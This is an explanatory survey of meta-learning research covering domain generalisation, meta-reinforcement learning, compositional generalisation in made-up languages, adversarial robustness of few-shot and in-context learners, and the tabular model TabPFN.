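Most of MLDG's small lead under the second rule came from one artificial collection of coloured digits, where both methods did worse than guessing. None of the eight methods beat ordinary training by more than a point on average under any of the rules. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the collections, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute to a larger network, augmentation and careful tuning. They note that rival methods might improve with the same care, so their study doesn't rule out a benefit from meta-learning.

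MLDG can't adapt to the new domain because it gets no examples from it. The result shows that simulating a change of domain during training didn't produce better features on these datasets, but it doesn't cover learners that get a few examples from the new domain at test time.

*Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2025) later tested this with far more varied training tasks. It used Meta-Album, a set of 30 small image datasets in ten domains, including plants, vehicles, microscope images and printed characters. Its model, GEOM, is a transformer that reads 25 labelled images, five from each of five classes, and then classifies a new one without changing its weights.

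Braccaioli and colleagues trained the model on nine domains and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for every domain. Accuracy on the excluded domain rose as the number of training datasets grew from nine to 18 to 27. The gains were smallest for microscope images, manufacturing and printed characters, where the researchers suspect simple visual details matter more than variety.

They also trained GEOM on nearly all of Meta-Album and tested it on outside datasets. Two larger versions of the collection let them vary the number of classes and the number of images separately, and a model trained on ImageNet, a much larger general collection, served as a comparison:

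| Training data | Everyday objects | Birds | Satellite images | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Album, 20 classes per dataset | 60.5% | 62.2% | 63.7% | 25.7% |
| Meta-Album, all classes | 79.0% | 88.9% | 78.4% | 31.4% |
| Meta-Album, all classes and more images of each | 76.3% | 90.4% | 79.3% | 31.7% |
| ImageNet | 85.3% | 79.6% | 56.7% | 27.9% |

Adding classes helped much more than adding images of the same classes. Training on Meta-Album also beat training on ImageNet by more than 20 points on satellite images, although the Meta-Album training datasets included some remote sensing. Skin lesions were less like the training data, and even the best version scored only about 12 points above chance on them.

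GEOM is good evidence that varied tasks make a meta-learner more general. It is weaker evidence that the inner loop helps, because these comparisons train the same kind of meta-learner on different data. GEOM also gets its features from a fixed network trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way, and meta-learning only determines how those features are used.

### Fine-tuning against meta-reinforcement learning

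In reinforcement learning, the equivalent baseline is to train on all the training tasks in the ordinary way, then fine-tune on the new one. In *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) objected that most tests of meta-reinforcement learning only varied a single task, for example by changing the friction under a running robot, so they compared the two approaches on tasks that differed more.

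Their meta-learners were RL², a simpler relative of MAML called Reptile, and PEARL, which uses recent experience to estimate what task it is in. All the agents saw the world as images. There were three sets of tests:

- **Coinrun**, a platform game from ProcGen. The agents trained on up to 10,000 levels and then had 2 million steps on each of 20 new levels. The fine-tuned agent learned fastest and finished best. Reptile improved less, and RL² didn't improve at all.
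- **RLBench**, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. The agents trained on ten tasks and were tested on an eleventh, with five different choices of test task. Fine-tuning did about as well as Reptile, and much better than PEARL or training from scratch.
- **Atari.** The agents trained on up to ten games and then had 100,000 steps on each of five others. Training from scratch was competitive with everything else, so neither kind of earlier training was reliably useful.

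The comparison with RL² and PEARL is uneven because both keep their weights fixed in a new task, while the fine-tuned agent kept adjusting its weights throughout the test. RL² was also designed to adapt within a few episodes. The comparison with Reptile is fairer because Reptile fine-tuned with the same algorithm for the same number of steps, and its more complicated outer loop still gave it no advantage over ordinary training. Mandi and colleagues add that ten training tasks may be too few for either approach.

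Mandi and colleagues had also chosen tasks that an agent can tell apart from a single image, as a person can tell Pong from Ms Pacman. PEARL started the new robot tasks about as well as the other agents but didn't improve with experience. They suspect that it had never needed experience to identify its task, because in training it could always tell from the image.

### Combining rules from a few examples

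The strongest case for the inner loop comes from a language experiment on systematicity, the ability to recombine known parts. For example, a child who learns the word "skip" can immediately understand "skip backwards" or "skip twice". Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks don't explain this ability. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used meta-learning to train it directly.

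Their tasks are tiny made-up languages in which phrases stand for rows of coloured circles. In one of them, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. Other words are instructions:

- "fep" repeats the circle before it three times, so "dax fep" means red, red, red
- "blicket" puts the second circle between two copies of the first, so "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green
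- "kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue, red.

The learner sees 14 phrases with their meanings and has to translate ten new ones. To translate "wif blicket dax kiki lug", it must apply two of the instructions in the right order and answer blue, green, red, green.

Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer on 100,000 of these languages. The words, colours and instructions changed each time, so the model couldn't memorise what "dax" meant and had to infer it from the examples. They then tested the model, with its weights fixed, on a combination of instructions they had kept out of training.

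In the best of ten training runs, the network got every answer right when it gave its most likely response. The 25 people who took the same test got 80.7% right. When the network's answers were sampled according to the probabilities it gave them, 82.4% were right, and many of its mistakes resembled human ones. This was partly because this version had trained on some deliberate errors of the kinds people make, at about the human rate.

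A more useful comparison is with the same type of network after ordinary training. Lake and Baroni made it on two existing benchmarks, SCAN, which turns instructions into sequences of actions, and COGS, which turns sentences into logical formulas. In one part of SCAN, the training data shows "jump" only by itself, and the test asks for phrases such as "jump around right twice". These are the error rates:

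| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, new uses of "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, new uses of "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, new uses of "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS, new uses of words | 6.08% | 0.87% |
| SCAN, longer outputs | not reported | 100% |
| COGS, three new sentence structures | not reported | 100% |

The meta-learning version shuffled the meanings of words during training and supplied examples of their current meanings. "Jump" might mean what "walk" usually means, so the network had to find each word's meaning in the examples and then apply the rest of the phrase to it. The ordinary network could memorise what each phrase meant. The researchers had to know which words were of the same type to shuffle them, and this gave the meta-learning network a small hint that the ordinary network didn't get.

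The model needed practice at combining as well as training on varied languages. When Lake and Baroni trained a version whose questions always repeated one of the examples, so that it only had to copy, it was much worse at predicting people's answers.

The network could put a new word into a familiar kind of sentence, but it could not handle sentences longer or more complex than those it had practised, as the two rows with 100% errors show. Lake and Baroni conclude that the approach works when the new task as a whole resembles the training tasks, even if the particular question is unlike the examples that come with it.

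Later critics found that the network was less reliable even on languages close to those it was trained on. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) reported in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that 179 of the 200 languages used to check the network during training had a combination of instructions that also occurred in the training languages, apart from the choice of words and colours. The network still had to work out which word meant what, but it may have memorised the behaviour of many of the combinations. On its three worst languages, it got only 41%, 52% and 54% of the answers right. In the worst one, it kept confusing a word that meant "twice" with one that meant "three times".

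In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had reported as perfectly systematic. They kept the examples from the original test but asked 100 other questions, each under every assignment of colours to words. The network answered 51 questions correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

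On one question that the model sometimes got right, its accuracy was 62% when the tested word meant green and 16% when it meant yellow, though the colour shouldn't matter. Some of its wrong answers fitted a second possible reading of the phrase, but about 30% of its answers fitted neither reading. That share was 14% when the examples were in a shuffled order.

The network also failed on an instruction to repeat something nine times, possibly only because its training outputs had never been longer than eight circles. But length can't explain why it failed on an instruction to give a circle just once, or why a version trained without instructions that produce four circles couldn't reliably repeat something four times. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect people would have no trouble with this, though they didn't test any people.

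These failures show that the network hadn't learned a general method for following rules. Even so, meta-learning cut errors on SCAN from nearly 100% to nearly none with the same type of network.

The approach also works outside language. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied it to puzzles in which shapes on a grid move, turn, flip, grow or change colour. One puzzle might show that L-shaped objects move down, that green objects flip, and that objects near a grey marker grow. It also shows these changes in pairs, and the network must work out what happens to a green L-shape near the marker.

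The test puzzles combined sets of three changes that the network had seen in training, but not together. A network with 5.7 million weights solved them systematically, clearly beat the general-purpose models o3-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and matched an 8-billion-weight system that had won a 2024 competition on similar puzzles. The comparison with the general-purpose models is weaker evidence about meta-learning than the one on SCAN, because those models are now old and hadn't trained on these puzzles. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a meta-trained network also combined rules correctly on new tasks, and like people it did better when similar examples were grouped together.

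### What the inner loop can add

The inner loop has a different job in the image experiments than in the language experiments, which is why their results seem to conflict on whether it matters. A frog looks like a frog in every image task, and only its label changes. Once a network has good features, a simple rule for comparing photographs is enough to classify them, which is why NIL worked. NIL still uses the labelled examples, but it does so through a rule that people wrote.

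A word's meaning changes from one made-up language to another. Suppose "dax" means red in half of the languages and blue in the other half. A network that ignores the examples can't translate it correctly more than half the time, however much data it trains on. To do better, the network has to learn within the task, and the rules for combining words are too complicated to learn by simply comparing features.

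In reinforcement learning, too, an agent needs an inner loop when it can't see which task it faces. An ordinary agent can learn many games like Pong at once, because it can see which one it is playing. The player of the two-armed machine needs an inner loop because it can't see whether the unknown arm is good. The code in Mastermind is also hidden, and there Lin and colleagues' ORBIT, trained on other games, did much better than a model given ordinary training on those same games.

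The amount of experience in the new task also matters. Fine-tuning, a human-designed way of learning within a task, often works well with thousands or millions of steps of experience. A learned inner loop is more useful when there are only a few examples or attempts, but it must have been trained on tasks that work in a similar way. On the bird photographs, five examples per class were enough for ordinary training to beat meta-learners trained on the wrong kind of task.

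A fair baseline needs the same data, augmentation and chance to fine-tune as the meta-learner, and equally careful tuning. A meta-learner can beat an ordinary network just by having better features, so it also helps to switch off its inner loop, as Raghu and colleagues did.

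## Adversarial training inside meta-learning

A few-shot learner that needs only five photographs of each class can still be easy to fool. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* (Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein, 2019) tested this by tampering with the new photographs the learner had to classify.

They used a standard attack called projected gradient descent. The attacker knows the network's weights and may change each of a pixel's three colour values, which run from 0 to 255, by at most 8. People rarely notice changes this small. The attack has four steps:

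1. Work out whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the network's error.
2. Move every value by 2 in the direction that increases it.
3. If a value is now more than 8 away from where it started, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat this 20 times.

Three popular meta-learners scored between 70% and 78% on clean photographs from mini-ImageNet, with five examples per class, but 0% on adversarially altered ones. Random guessing would still have scored 20% on the altered ones, because it doesn't depend on the image.

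Adversarial training in the inner loop alone did little to make MAML robust. Goldblum and colleagues took a MAML learner that had been meta-trained without attacks and let it adapt to attacked versions of the labelled photographs. Its accuracy on attacked images rose from 0.03% to only 1.55%, and its accuracy on clean images fell from 60% to 32%. A few attacked examples evidently can't repair fragile features learned in the outer loop.

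### Adversarial querying

Goldblum and colleagues therefore moved the attack to the outer loop, in a method they call adversarial querying. In each training task, the learner adapts to clean labelled photographs as usual. The attacker then alters the new photographs, and the outer loop adjusts the starting weights to reduce the error on the altered versions:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{S,(x,y)}\left[\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(F_{A(\theta,S)},\;x+\delta,\;y\big)\right]$$

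Here $S$ is the set of labelled photographs, and $F_{A(\theta,S)}$ is the network after it has adapted to them from the starting weights $\theta$. The new photograph is $x$, its correct class is $y$, and $\delta$ is the attacker's change, which can be no larger than $\epsilon$. The "max" is the damage done by the worst such change, and the "min" means choosing starting weights that keep this damage small.

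Once trained, the learner needs only clean examples to adapt to a new task. The extra computation happens during meta-training, because each step of the attack requires its own pass through the network. With a seven-step attack, the outer loop takes about eight times as many passes as in standard meta-learning.

For comparison, Goldblum and colleagues trained the same networks with ordinary adversarial training on all the training classes at once, then fitted the same kind of last layer to each new task. These are the accuracies on clean and attacked mini-ImageNet photographs, with five examples per class. R2-D2 and MetaOptNet are meta-learners that adapt only the last layer.

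| Learner | Standard meta-learning: clean / attacked | Ordinary adversarial training: clean / attacked | Adversarial querying: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 60.3% / 0.03% | 32.8% / 18.0% | 33.5% / 23.1% |
| ProtoNet | 70.2% / 0% | 31.1% / 22.3% | 52.0% / 28.0% |
| R2-D2 | 73.0% / 0% | 39.1% / 25.3% | 57.9% / 31.5% |
| MetaOptNet | 78.1% / 0% | 50.2% / 22.5% | 60.7% / 28.1% |

Adversarial querying outperformed ordinary adversarial training in every row, on both clean and attacked images. This is better evidence for meta-learning than most few-shot comparisons, because the baseline used the same data and network and was also adversarially trained. But part of the lead may come from the choice of settings, because the researchers didn't search for the best ones.

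Scores under attack are still low, given that guessing would score 20%. With one example per class, R2-D2 scored 20.6% under attack and the other three scored less than 20%. ProtoNet was slightly less robust in that one-example setting than its ordinary counterpart. The method did better on CIFAR-FS, a collection of smaller images, where R2-D2 with five examples per class scored 44.8% under attack, compared with 33.3% for ordinary adversarial training. All of these tests were within-range and used the same kind of attack used in training.

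The inner loop again seems to have contributed little. When Goldblum and colleagues let MAML adapt only its last layer, its accuracy under attack rose from 23.1% to 25.2% and its clean accuracy from 33.5% to 40.1%. This fits Raghu and colleagues' finding that MAML succeeds mainly because of the features it starts with. Attacking the labelled photographs during training as well didn't improve robustness.

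An earlier method, ADML, also combined MAML with adversarial training. Its accuracy under attack was 18.5%, lower than that of adversarial querying with MAML, but its clean accuracy was higher, at 47.8%. The choice between them therefore depends on how likely an attack is.

### A learned optimiser that has seen attacks

The learned optimiser in *Learning to Learn from Mistakes* is a small recurrent network that receives the gradient for each weight (how much, and in which direction, the error would change if that weight changed) and outputs how far to move the weight. It uses the same rule for every weight but keeps a separate memory for each.

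The researchers split the training images in half. They trained the optimiser on one half, including attacked images, and then used the optimiser to train networks on clean images from the other half.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the new networks' error on attacked images fell about as fast as it did with Adam, a standard hand-designed optimiser, and sometimes faster. Results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, were similar for a one-step attack, but the improvement was slight for a stronger seven-step attack.

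These results are weak evidence of robustness. The plots show a measure of error during training instead of the share of attacked images that the networks classified correctly, so it isn't clear how often an attacker would have succeeded. The MNIST networks had only 20 hidden units and trained for 100 steps. They also always started from the same weights, so the optimiser may have learned to train networks well only from that starting point.

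The optimiser also failed on networks with a different activation function, the simple formula each unit applies to its input, and on networks with a noticeably different design. A defence meant to spare people the effort of adversarial training would have to work on more than one kind of network.

### Finding the robust features in a new task

Adversarial querying produces one set of robust features for all tasks. This may not be enough if a feature that is reliable in one task is fragile in the next, because the learner must then use each task's examples to find out which features are safe. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, proved that a very simple transformer can learn to do this.

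In the training tasks, each input is a list of numbers belonging to one of two classes. One number is a strong feature, which is always 1 for the first class and −1 for the second. The others are weak features, which lean in the same direction but only slightly. In a photograph, a strong feature might be the shape of an animal, and a weak one a faint texture that people don't notice but that helps predict the label. The strong feature is at a different position in the list in each task.

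The transformer receives clean labelled examples and one new input, which an attacker may have altered by shifting every feature a little. The outer loop trains it on many such tasks. It then adapts to new tasks by in-context learning.

A small calculation shows what the transformer can gain from the examples. Suppose an input from the first class has one strong feature with a value of 160 and 100 weak features with a value of 8 each, while an input from the second class has the same values with minus signs. The attacker may shift every feature by 16. A learner that adds up the features and predicts the first class when the total is positive gets 160 + 800 = 960 for a clean input from that class, so it answers correctly. The attack lowers the total by 101 × 16 = 1,616 to −656, and the learner predicts the wrong class.

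Now suppose the learner first multiplies each feature by its typical size in the examples. The clean total is

$$160\times160+100\times(8\times8)=32{,}000,$$

and the attack lowers it by

$$16\times(160+100\times8)=15{,}360.$$

The total stays positive, so the answer is still right. With these numbers, the simple sum fails once there are 18 weak features for every strong one, while the weighted sum works until there are 360.

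Kumano and colleagues prove that the outer loop's best solution is essentially the simple sum without attacks, and essentially the weighted sum with moderately sized attacks. If strong features are 20 times as large as weak ones, standard training leaves the transformer vulnerable once there are roughly 20 weak features per strong one, and adversarial training raises that limit to roughly 400. The outer loop finds the same weights whichever feature is strong, so the transformer has to infer which one is strong from the examples. The inner loop is therefore needed here, as it was for Lake and Baroni's made-up languages. The proof also covers new tasks with several strong features, or with features unrelated to the class.

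However, when weak features vastly outnumber strong ones, the transformer's best solution under adversarial training is to output zero for every input, so it doesn't choose a class. A simple rule based on the largest feature would still solve the training tasks under attack, but this kind of transformer can't represent it.

Kumano and colleagues also tested the transformer on pairs of image classes. On handwritten digits, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 4% to 72%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94% to 93%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 21% to 34%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes.

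### The best possible robustness on one family of tasks

The 2025 theorem gives conditions under which the transformer's answers are robust on average, but it doesn't show how often the transformer is wrong or whether another method could do better. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) answers both questions for a different family of tasks.

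Each task again has two classes. The inputs from each class form a normally distributed cloud of points, and the centres of the two clouds are the same distance from zero in opposite directions. The clouds have the same shape, which can be wider in some directions than in others. Every task uses the same two clouds but rotates them at random, so a new task almost certainly has an orientation that did not appear in the transformer's training.

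An attacker may move a new input by a total distance $\rho$ in any direction. If $\mu$ is the centre of the first cloud and $\Sigma$ is its covariance, which describes its width in each direction, the best rule under attack adds up the input's coordinates using the weights

$$w=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad\text{where}\quad\tau\,\|(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\|=\rho.$$

The sign of the total gives the class. With no attack, $\tau$ is zero, and the rule relies heavily on directions where the cloud is narrow, since these are the most precise. $\tau$ grows with the attack, and the rule then relies more on directions where the two centres are far apart, since these are harder for the attacker to overcome.

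For example, suppose a classifier uses two measurements. The first averages 1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of 0.5. The second averages 0.2 or −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Without an attack, the best rule gives the second measurement 20 times as much weight as the first and is wrong about four times in a million. An attacker who can move the input by 0.3 makes that rule wrong 82% of the time. The best rule under this attack gives the first measurement slightly more weight than the second. It is wrong about 6% of the time under attack and 1% without one.

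The main theorem says that adversarial training across tasks brings a transformer close to the best rule for each new task. Let $T$ be the number of training tasks and $N$ the number of clean examples in each task. With high probability, the transformer's error under attack exceeds the lowest error that any method could achieve by no more than a constant multiple of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{1}{N}.$$

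Four times as many training tasks halve the first term, and twice as many examples halve the second. Both numbers have to grow for the gap to disappear. The theorem assumes that:

- the attack is too small to move one cloud's centre all the way to zero
- the transformer has enough layers, which in the example with two measurements means at least two
- training finds the best weights for the training tasks, which in practice it might not.

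Kumano proves separately that gradual training reaches the best rule, but only for a two-layer transformer with most of its weights already set.

Standard training can't achieve the same result. Kumano proves that even with unlimited tasks and examples, the trained model's error under attack stays a fixed amount above the minimum, unless the cloud has the same width in every direction that matters. Training on varied tasks doesn't produce this kind of robustness unless it includes attacks.

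The theorem shows that the outer loop finds a method from attacked tasks whose error approaches the minimum with enough examples, without anyone giving it the formula for the best rule. It doesn't show that meta-learning beats a hand-written method. Earlier researchers had already worked out the formula, so a person could write a program that estimates the centre and widths from the examples and then applies it. With enough examples, that program's error would approach the same minimum.

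### How far these models are from ones in use

The transformers in both theorems are much simpler and less powerful than modern ones. They use linear attention, a simplified way of combining information from the examples, and their output is a weighted sum of the new input's features. The tasks have only two classes, and in the 2026 theorem all tasks share the same pair of clouds.

Kumano did test a more realistic model, with six layers and the standard form of attention, on photographs. Before the transformer received a photograph, a standard method compressed it into several hundred numbers, and the attacker altered those numbers. Each task had 50 clean examples from each of two new classes. These are the average accuracies over five runs:

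| Photographs | Standard training: clean / attacked | Adversarial training: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 77.4% / 27.6% | 67.0% / 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | 78.0% / 23.8% | 74.6% / 62.4% |

Adversarial training clearly helped, though on Tiny ImageNet accuracy under attack was barely better than guessing. The comparison also lacks the baseline that Goldblum and colleagues used (ordinary adversarial training on the same classes, followed by a new last layer), so we can't tell whether the transformer did better because it had learned how to learn robustly or because its training had included attacked images.

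Work on larger vision models supports the idea that robustness has to come from the initial training. Hua (2024), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, tested several methods that adapt a pretrained model by adjusting only a small part of it. Even with adversarial training during adaptation, these methods failed or did much worse with a standard pretrained model than with a robust one. Starting from CLIP, a large model trained on images and their captions, didn't solve the problem. The attempt to make MAML robust during adaptation failed in the same way.

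Nobody has shown that adversarial training on one set of tasks can keep a model of the size companies now deploy robust on unrelated new tasks. Kumano says the practical value of such models remains unknown at that scale and hopes large organisations will pay for the experiments. The economic case for such models is that one organisation could pay for adversarial training once and everyone else could adapt the model cheaply.

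### Attacks on the examples

In both theorems, and in adversarial querying, the attacker can alter the new input but not the labelled examples. A real attacker might also alter the examples, particularly if they come from the internet or from users.

*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* studied attacks that alter the prompt to force a particular output. The attacks worked on linear transformers and on transformers with the GPT-2 architecture. Adversarial training, either during the original training or afterwards, made the transformers significantly more resistant.

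In reinforcement learning, an attacker can falsify the rewards. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* trains a transformer agent against a group of attackers. The attackers learn to change the rewards so that the agent earns as little true reward as possible, while the agent learns to find the best actions anyway. On bandit problems, the agent did significantly better than hand-designed algorithms, including some built to cope with false rewards. *Efficiently Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Generalization and Adaptation* uses an outer loop that includes training environments altered to be difficult for the agent, and reports that this helps the agent cope with disturbances.

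These agents probably learned defences suited to the attackers they trained with, much as RL² learned to explore in a way that suited its training tasks. Testing them against a new kind of attacker would be equivalent to testing on tasks outside the training range.

### When the attack changes

Training against one attack can leave a model open to others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured this for ordinary image classifiers in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*. They trained networks against five kinds of distortion and tested each network against all five at several strengths, 32 attacks in total. Three of the kinds change colour values but limit the change in different ways. A fourth alters the image in the representation used by JPEG compression. The fifth, elastic deformation, warps the image slightly.

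How much protection carries over to other attacks depends a lot on which attack a network trains against. The clearest failure was training against strong warping, which made networks better at resisting warping but worse at resisting all four of the other kinds of attack. Training with a limit on the total size of the change (known as $L_2$) transferred better than training with the more common limit on the change to each colour value (known as $L_\infty$). Networks trained with the $L_2$ limit were slightly weaker against $L_\infty$ attacks but stronger against everything else.

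A second paper by the same team, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), was more pessimistic. It introduced four new attacks and found that the defences of the time gave little protection against attacks they had not been trained on.

Adversarial querying uses the same kind of training as the ordinary networks in these experiments, so it may well have the same weakness, although those networks didn't learn new tasks. Goldblum and colleagues found that their learners also resisted several other strong attacks, but most of these seem to have been different ways of searching for small changes in colour. Kumano's theorem also assumes that the attack has the same form and strength after training as during it.

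Meta-learning could in principle treat each kind of attack as a separate task and learn to adapt to new kinds. *Learning to Learn from Mistakes* suggests, as future work, training the optimiser on several kinds of attack at once, which would be a step towards this.

*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes its method as a meta-learning framework for handling several kinds of attack. The method trains two or three copies of the same network, each on a different task, such as classifying clean images, resisting $L_\infty$ attacks or resisting $L_2$ attacks. Another network holds a running average of the copies' weights. Late in training, the copies restart from this average every few rounds, which stops them from drifting too far apart.

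The averaged network is the final product. It classifies new images from its training classes and resists the kinds of attack it was trained on, but it stays fixed after training, with no inner loop to adapt it to new tasks. "Adversarial training with weight averaging" would therefore describe the method better than "meta-learning".

It does work well as an ordinary defence. These are results on CIFAR-10 for a medium-sized network, using AutoAttack, a demanding combination of four attacks:

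| Training | Clean | $L_\infty$ attacks | $L_2$ attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, $L_\infty$ only | 87.3% | 46.1% | 54.0% |
| Adversarial training, both kinds | 87.6% | 45.6% | 63.0% |
| Generalist, clean and $L_\infty$ | 91.0% | 52.9% | 59.0% |
| Generalist, both kinds of attack | 88.1% | 53.3% | 68.1% |
| Generalist, all three jobs | 89.7% | 50.6% | 63.4% |

Some protection carried over from one kind of attack to the other. A network trained only against $L_\infty$ attacks still classified 54% of the images correctly under $L_2$ attacks. Training against both kinds raised that to 63%.

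Wang and colleagues also give each network a combined score, the average of its results on the two kinds of attack. This overstates robustness, because a real attacker could use whichever attack worked. The network in the fourth row has a combined score of 60.7%, but it can't have withstood both attacks on more than 53.3% of the images.

The networks were also tested on blurred, darkened or otherwise degraded photographs that they had not trained on. The version with all three jobs scored 79.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 74.8% for adversarial training against $L_\infty$ attacks alone. It generalised better to poor-quality images, but the damage wasn't chosen to fool the network, so the result doesn't show that the network would resist a new kind of attack.

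### What robustness costs

Defended image classifiers remain much less accurate under attack than on clean images. On ImageNet, which has more classes and larger photographs, the best Generalist network for $L_\infty$ attacks classified about 68% of clean images correctly, but only 39.8% when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 4. Ordinary adversarial training scored 38.1% under the same attack, so the averaging added less than two points. Larger networks might do better. In October 2026, Kumano still described adversarial training as one of the most reliable defences, and noted that some defences that need less computation had seemed to work but failed against stronger attacks.

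Robust networks also tend to be less accurate when nobody is attacking. Adversarial querying reduced R2-D2's accuracy on clean mini-ImageNet photographs from 73.0% to 57.9%. Goldblum and colleagues tried a version with an adjustable balance between clean and attacked accuracy. Compared with plain adversarial querying, one setting raised accuracy under attack by less than one point and lowered clean accuracy by more than six. Giving robustness even more weight sharply reduced both, to 34.3% on clean photographs and 22.0% on attacked ones.

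The theory suggests that some of this loss is unavoidable. Weak features can be very informative when nobody tampers with them, but a robust learner has to give them less weight. Kumano and colleagues prove this for a case in which the weak features are always right but the single strong feature is right only with probability $p$. If $p$ is 0.9, the strong feature is 20 times as large as each weak one, and there are between 21 and 319 weak features, a transformer with standard training classifies every clean input correctly. An adversarially trained one is wrong on the 10% of inputs where the strong feature is misleading. Kumano shows that for the two-cloud tasks, the loss can remain even with unlimited training tasks and examples.

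Robust learners also need more examples of each new task. In one version of the two-cloud problem, Kumano compares how many examples a learner needs to get within a fixed distance of the lowest possible error. One example is enough for clean inputs, but for attacked inputs the number grows with the square root of the number of features, so images with 100 times as many features would require about ten times as many examples.

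An experiment with 100 features showed a related effect. Kumano trained ten-layer transformers on 1,000 tasks and varied the number of examples in each:

| Examples per task | Standard training: clean / attacked | Adversarial training: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% / 63.5% | 84.8% / 67.8% |
| 50 | 95.1% / 52.8% | 92.4% / 75.5% |
| 100 | 98.0% / 45.1% | 93.6% / 76.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% / 45.1% | 94.0% / 77.6% |

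With standard training, more examples made the transformer more accurate on clean inputs but easier to fool. It probably needs many examples to find the precise, fragile directions that help most on clean inputs, and an attacker can exploit its reliance on them. Scores under attack varied between runs by as much as 20 points either way, but the adversarially trained transformer's scores did not fall as examples were added.

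## TabPFN: accuracy on new tables and behaviour under attack

TabPFN (Tabular Prior-data Fitted Network) fills in a missing column of a table. For example, given a table of past loan applicants and whether they repaid, it can predict which new applicants will repay. Like the transformers Kumano designed to test a theory, it learns new tasks from labelled examples in its input, but people use it on real data. Researchers have tested it both on unfamiliar tasks and under attack.

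### Training on artificial tables

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, published in *Nature*, describe the second version of TabPFN. They trained it entirely on artificial tables, about 130 million for each model. The procedure works like this:

1. Draw a random causal graph, which is a set of quantities joined by arrows that show which ones influence which.
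2. Give each arrow a random rule, such as a small neural network or a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions), and add some noise.
3. For each row of the table, feed random numbers into the quantities that have no causes, then follow the arrows to calculate the rest.
4. Choose some of the quantities as columns and one as the label. In some tables, also delete cells, distort the values or round them into a few steps.
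5. Hide the label in some rows and have the network predict it from the rest of the table. The outer loop adjusts the network's weights to make the right answers more probable.

The label doesn't have to be caused by the other columns. If a hidden quantity influences both a column and the label, the column will help to predict the label even though neither causes the other. This often happens in real data.

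This training took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards, and the weights then stay fixed. When TabPFN is given a real table, it takes the labelled rows as context and predicts the missing labels in a single pass through the network. Like Lake and Baroni's network, it needs this inner loop because the meaning of its inputs changes from task to task. The third column might be age in one table and temperature in the next, so the network can learn how a column helps predict the label only from the labelled rows.

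### Why the predictions are approximately Bayesian

A small example shows what the outer loop teaches. Suppose that in half of the training tables, a certain column matches the label 90% of the time, and in the other half it is irrelevant and matches 50% of the time. The network sees three labelled rows, and the column matches the label in all of them. The chance of this is $0.9^3=0.729$ in the first kind of table and $0.5^3=0.125$ in the second, so the probability that the column is useful is

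$$\frac{0.729}{0.729+0.125}\approx 0.85.$$

The probability of a match in the next row is then about $0.85\times0.9+0.15\times0.5\approx0.84$.

Nobody gives the network this calculation. But among all the training tables that start with three matches, the fourth row matches 84% of the time. The training loss for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. If the network gives a match the probability $q$, its average loss on these tables is

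$$-0.84\log q-0.16\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $q=0.84$. The outer loop therefore pushes the network towards the Bayesian answer. In general, with $D$ for the labelled rows, $x$ for the new row and $\phi$ for a mechanism that could have produced the table, the network learns to approximate

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\phi)\,p(\phi\mid D)\,d\phi.$$

This is an average of the predictions each mechanism would make, with more weight on mechanisms that are common in training and fit the labelled rows well. As with Mikulik and colleagues' agents, the answer is right only when mechanisms are as common as they were in the training tasks. If useful columns were much rarer in real tables than in the artificial ones, 84% would be too high.

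### Accuracy on real tables

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 real datasets with categories to predict and 28 with numbers to predict. These had at most 10,000 rows, 500 columns and 10 categories. The strongest rivals were programs such as CatBoost and XGBoost, which add together many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Such programs had been the best methods for tables for about 20 years. Tuning means trying out many settings for each dataset, for up to four hours:

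| Test | TabPFN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Categories, default settings | 0.939 | 0.752 |
| Categories, tuned | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Numbers, default settings | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Numbers, tuned | 0.968 | 0.875 |

The scores make the gaps look large because the best method on each dataset gets 1 and the worst gets 0, however close they are. Without this rescaling, *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports averages of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost across 49 datasets.

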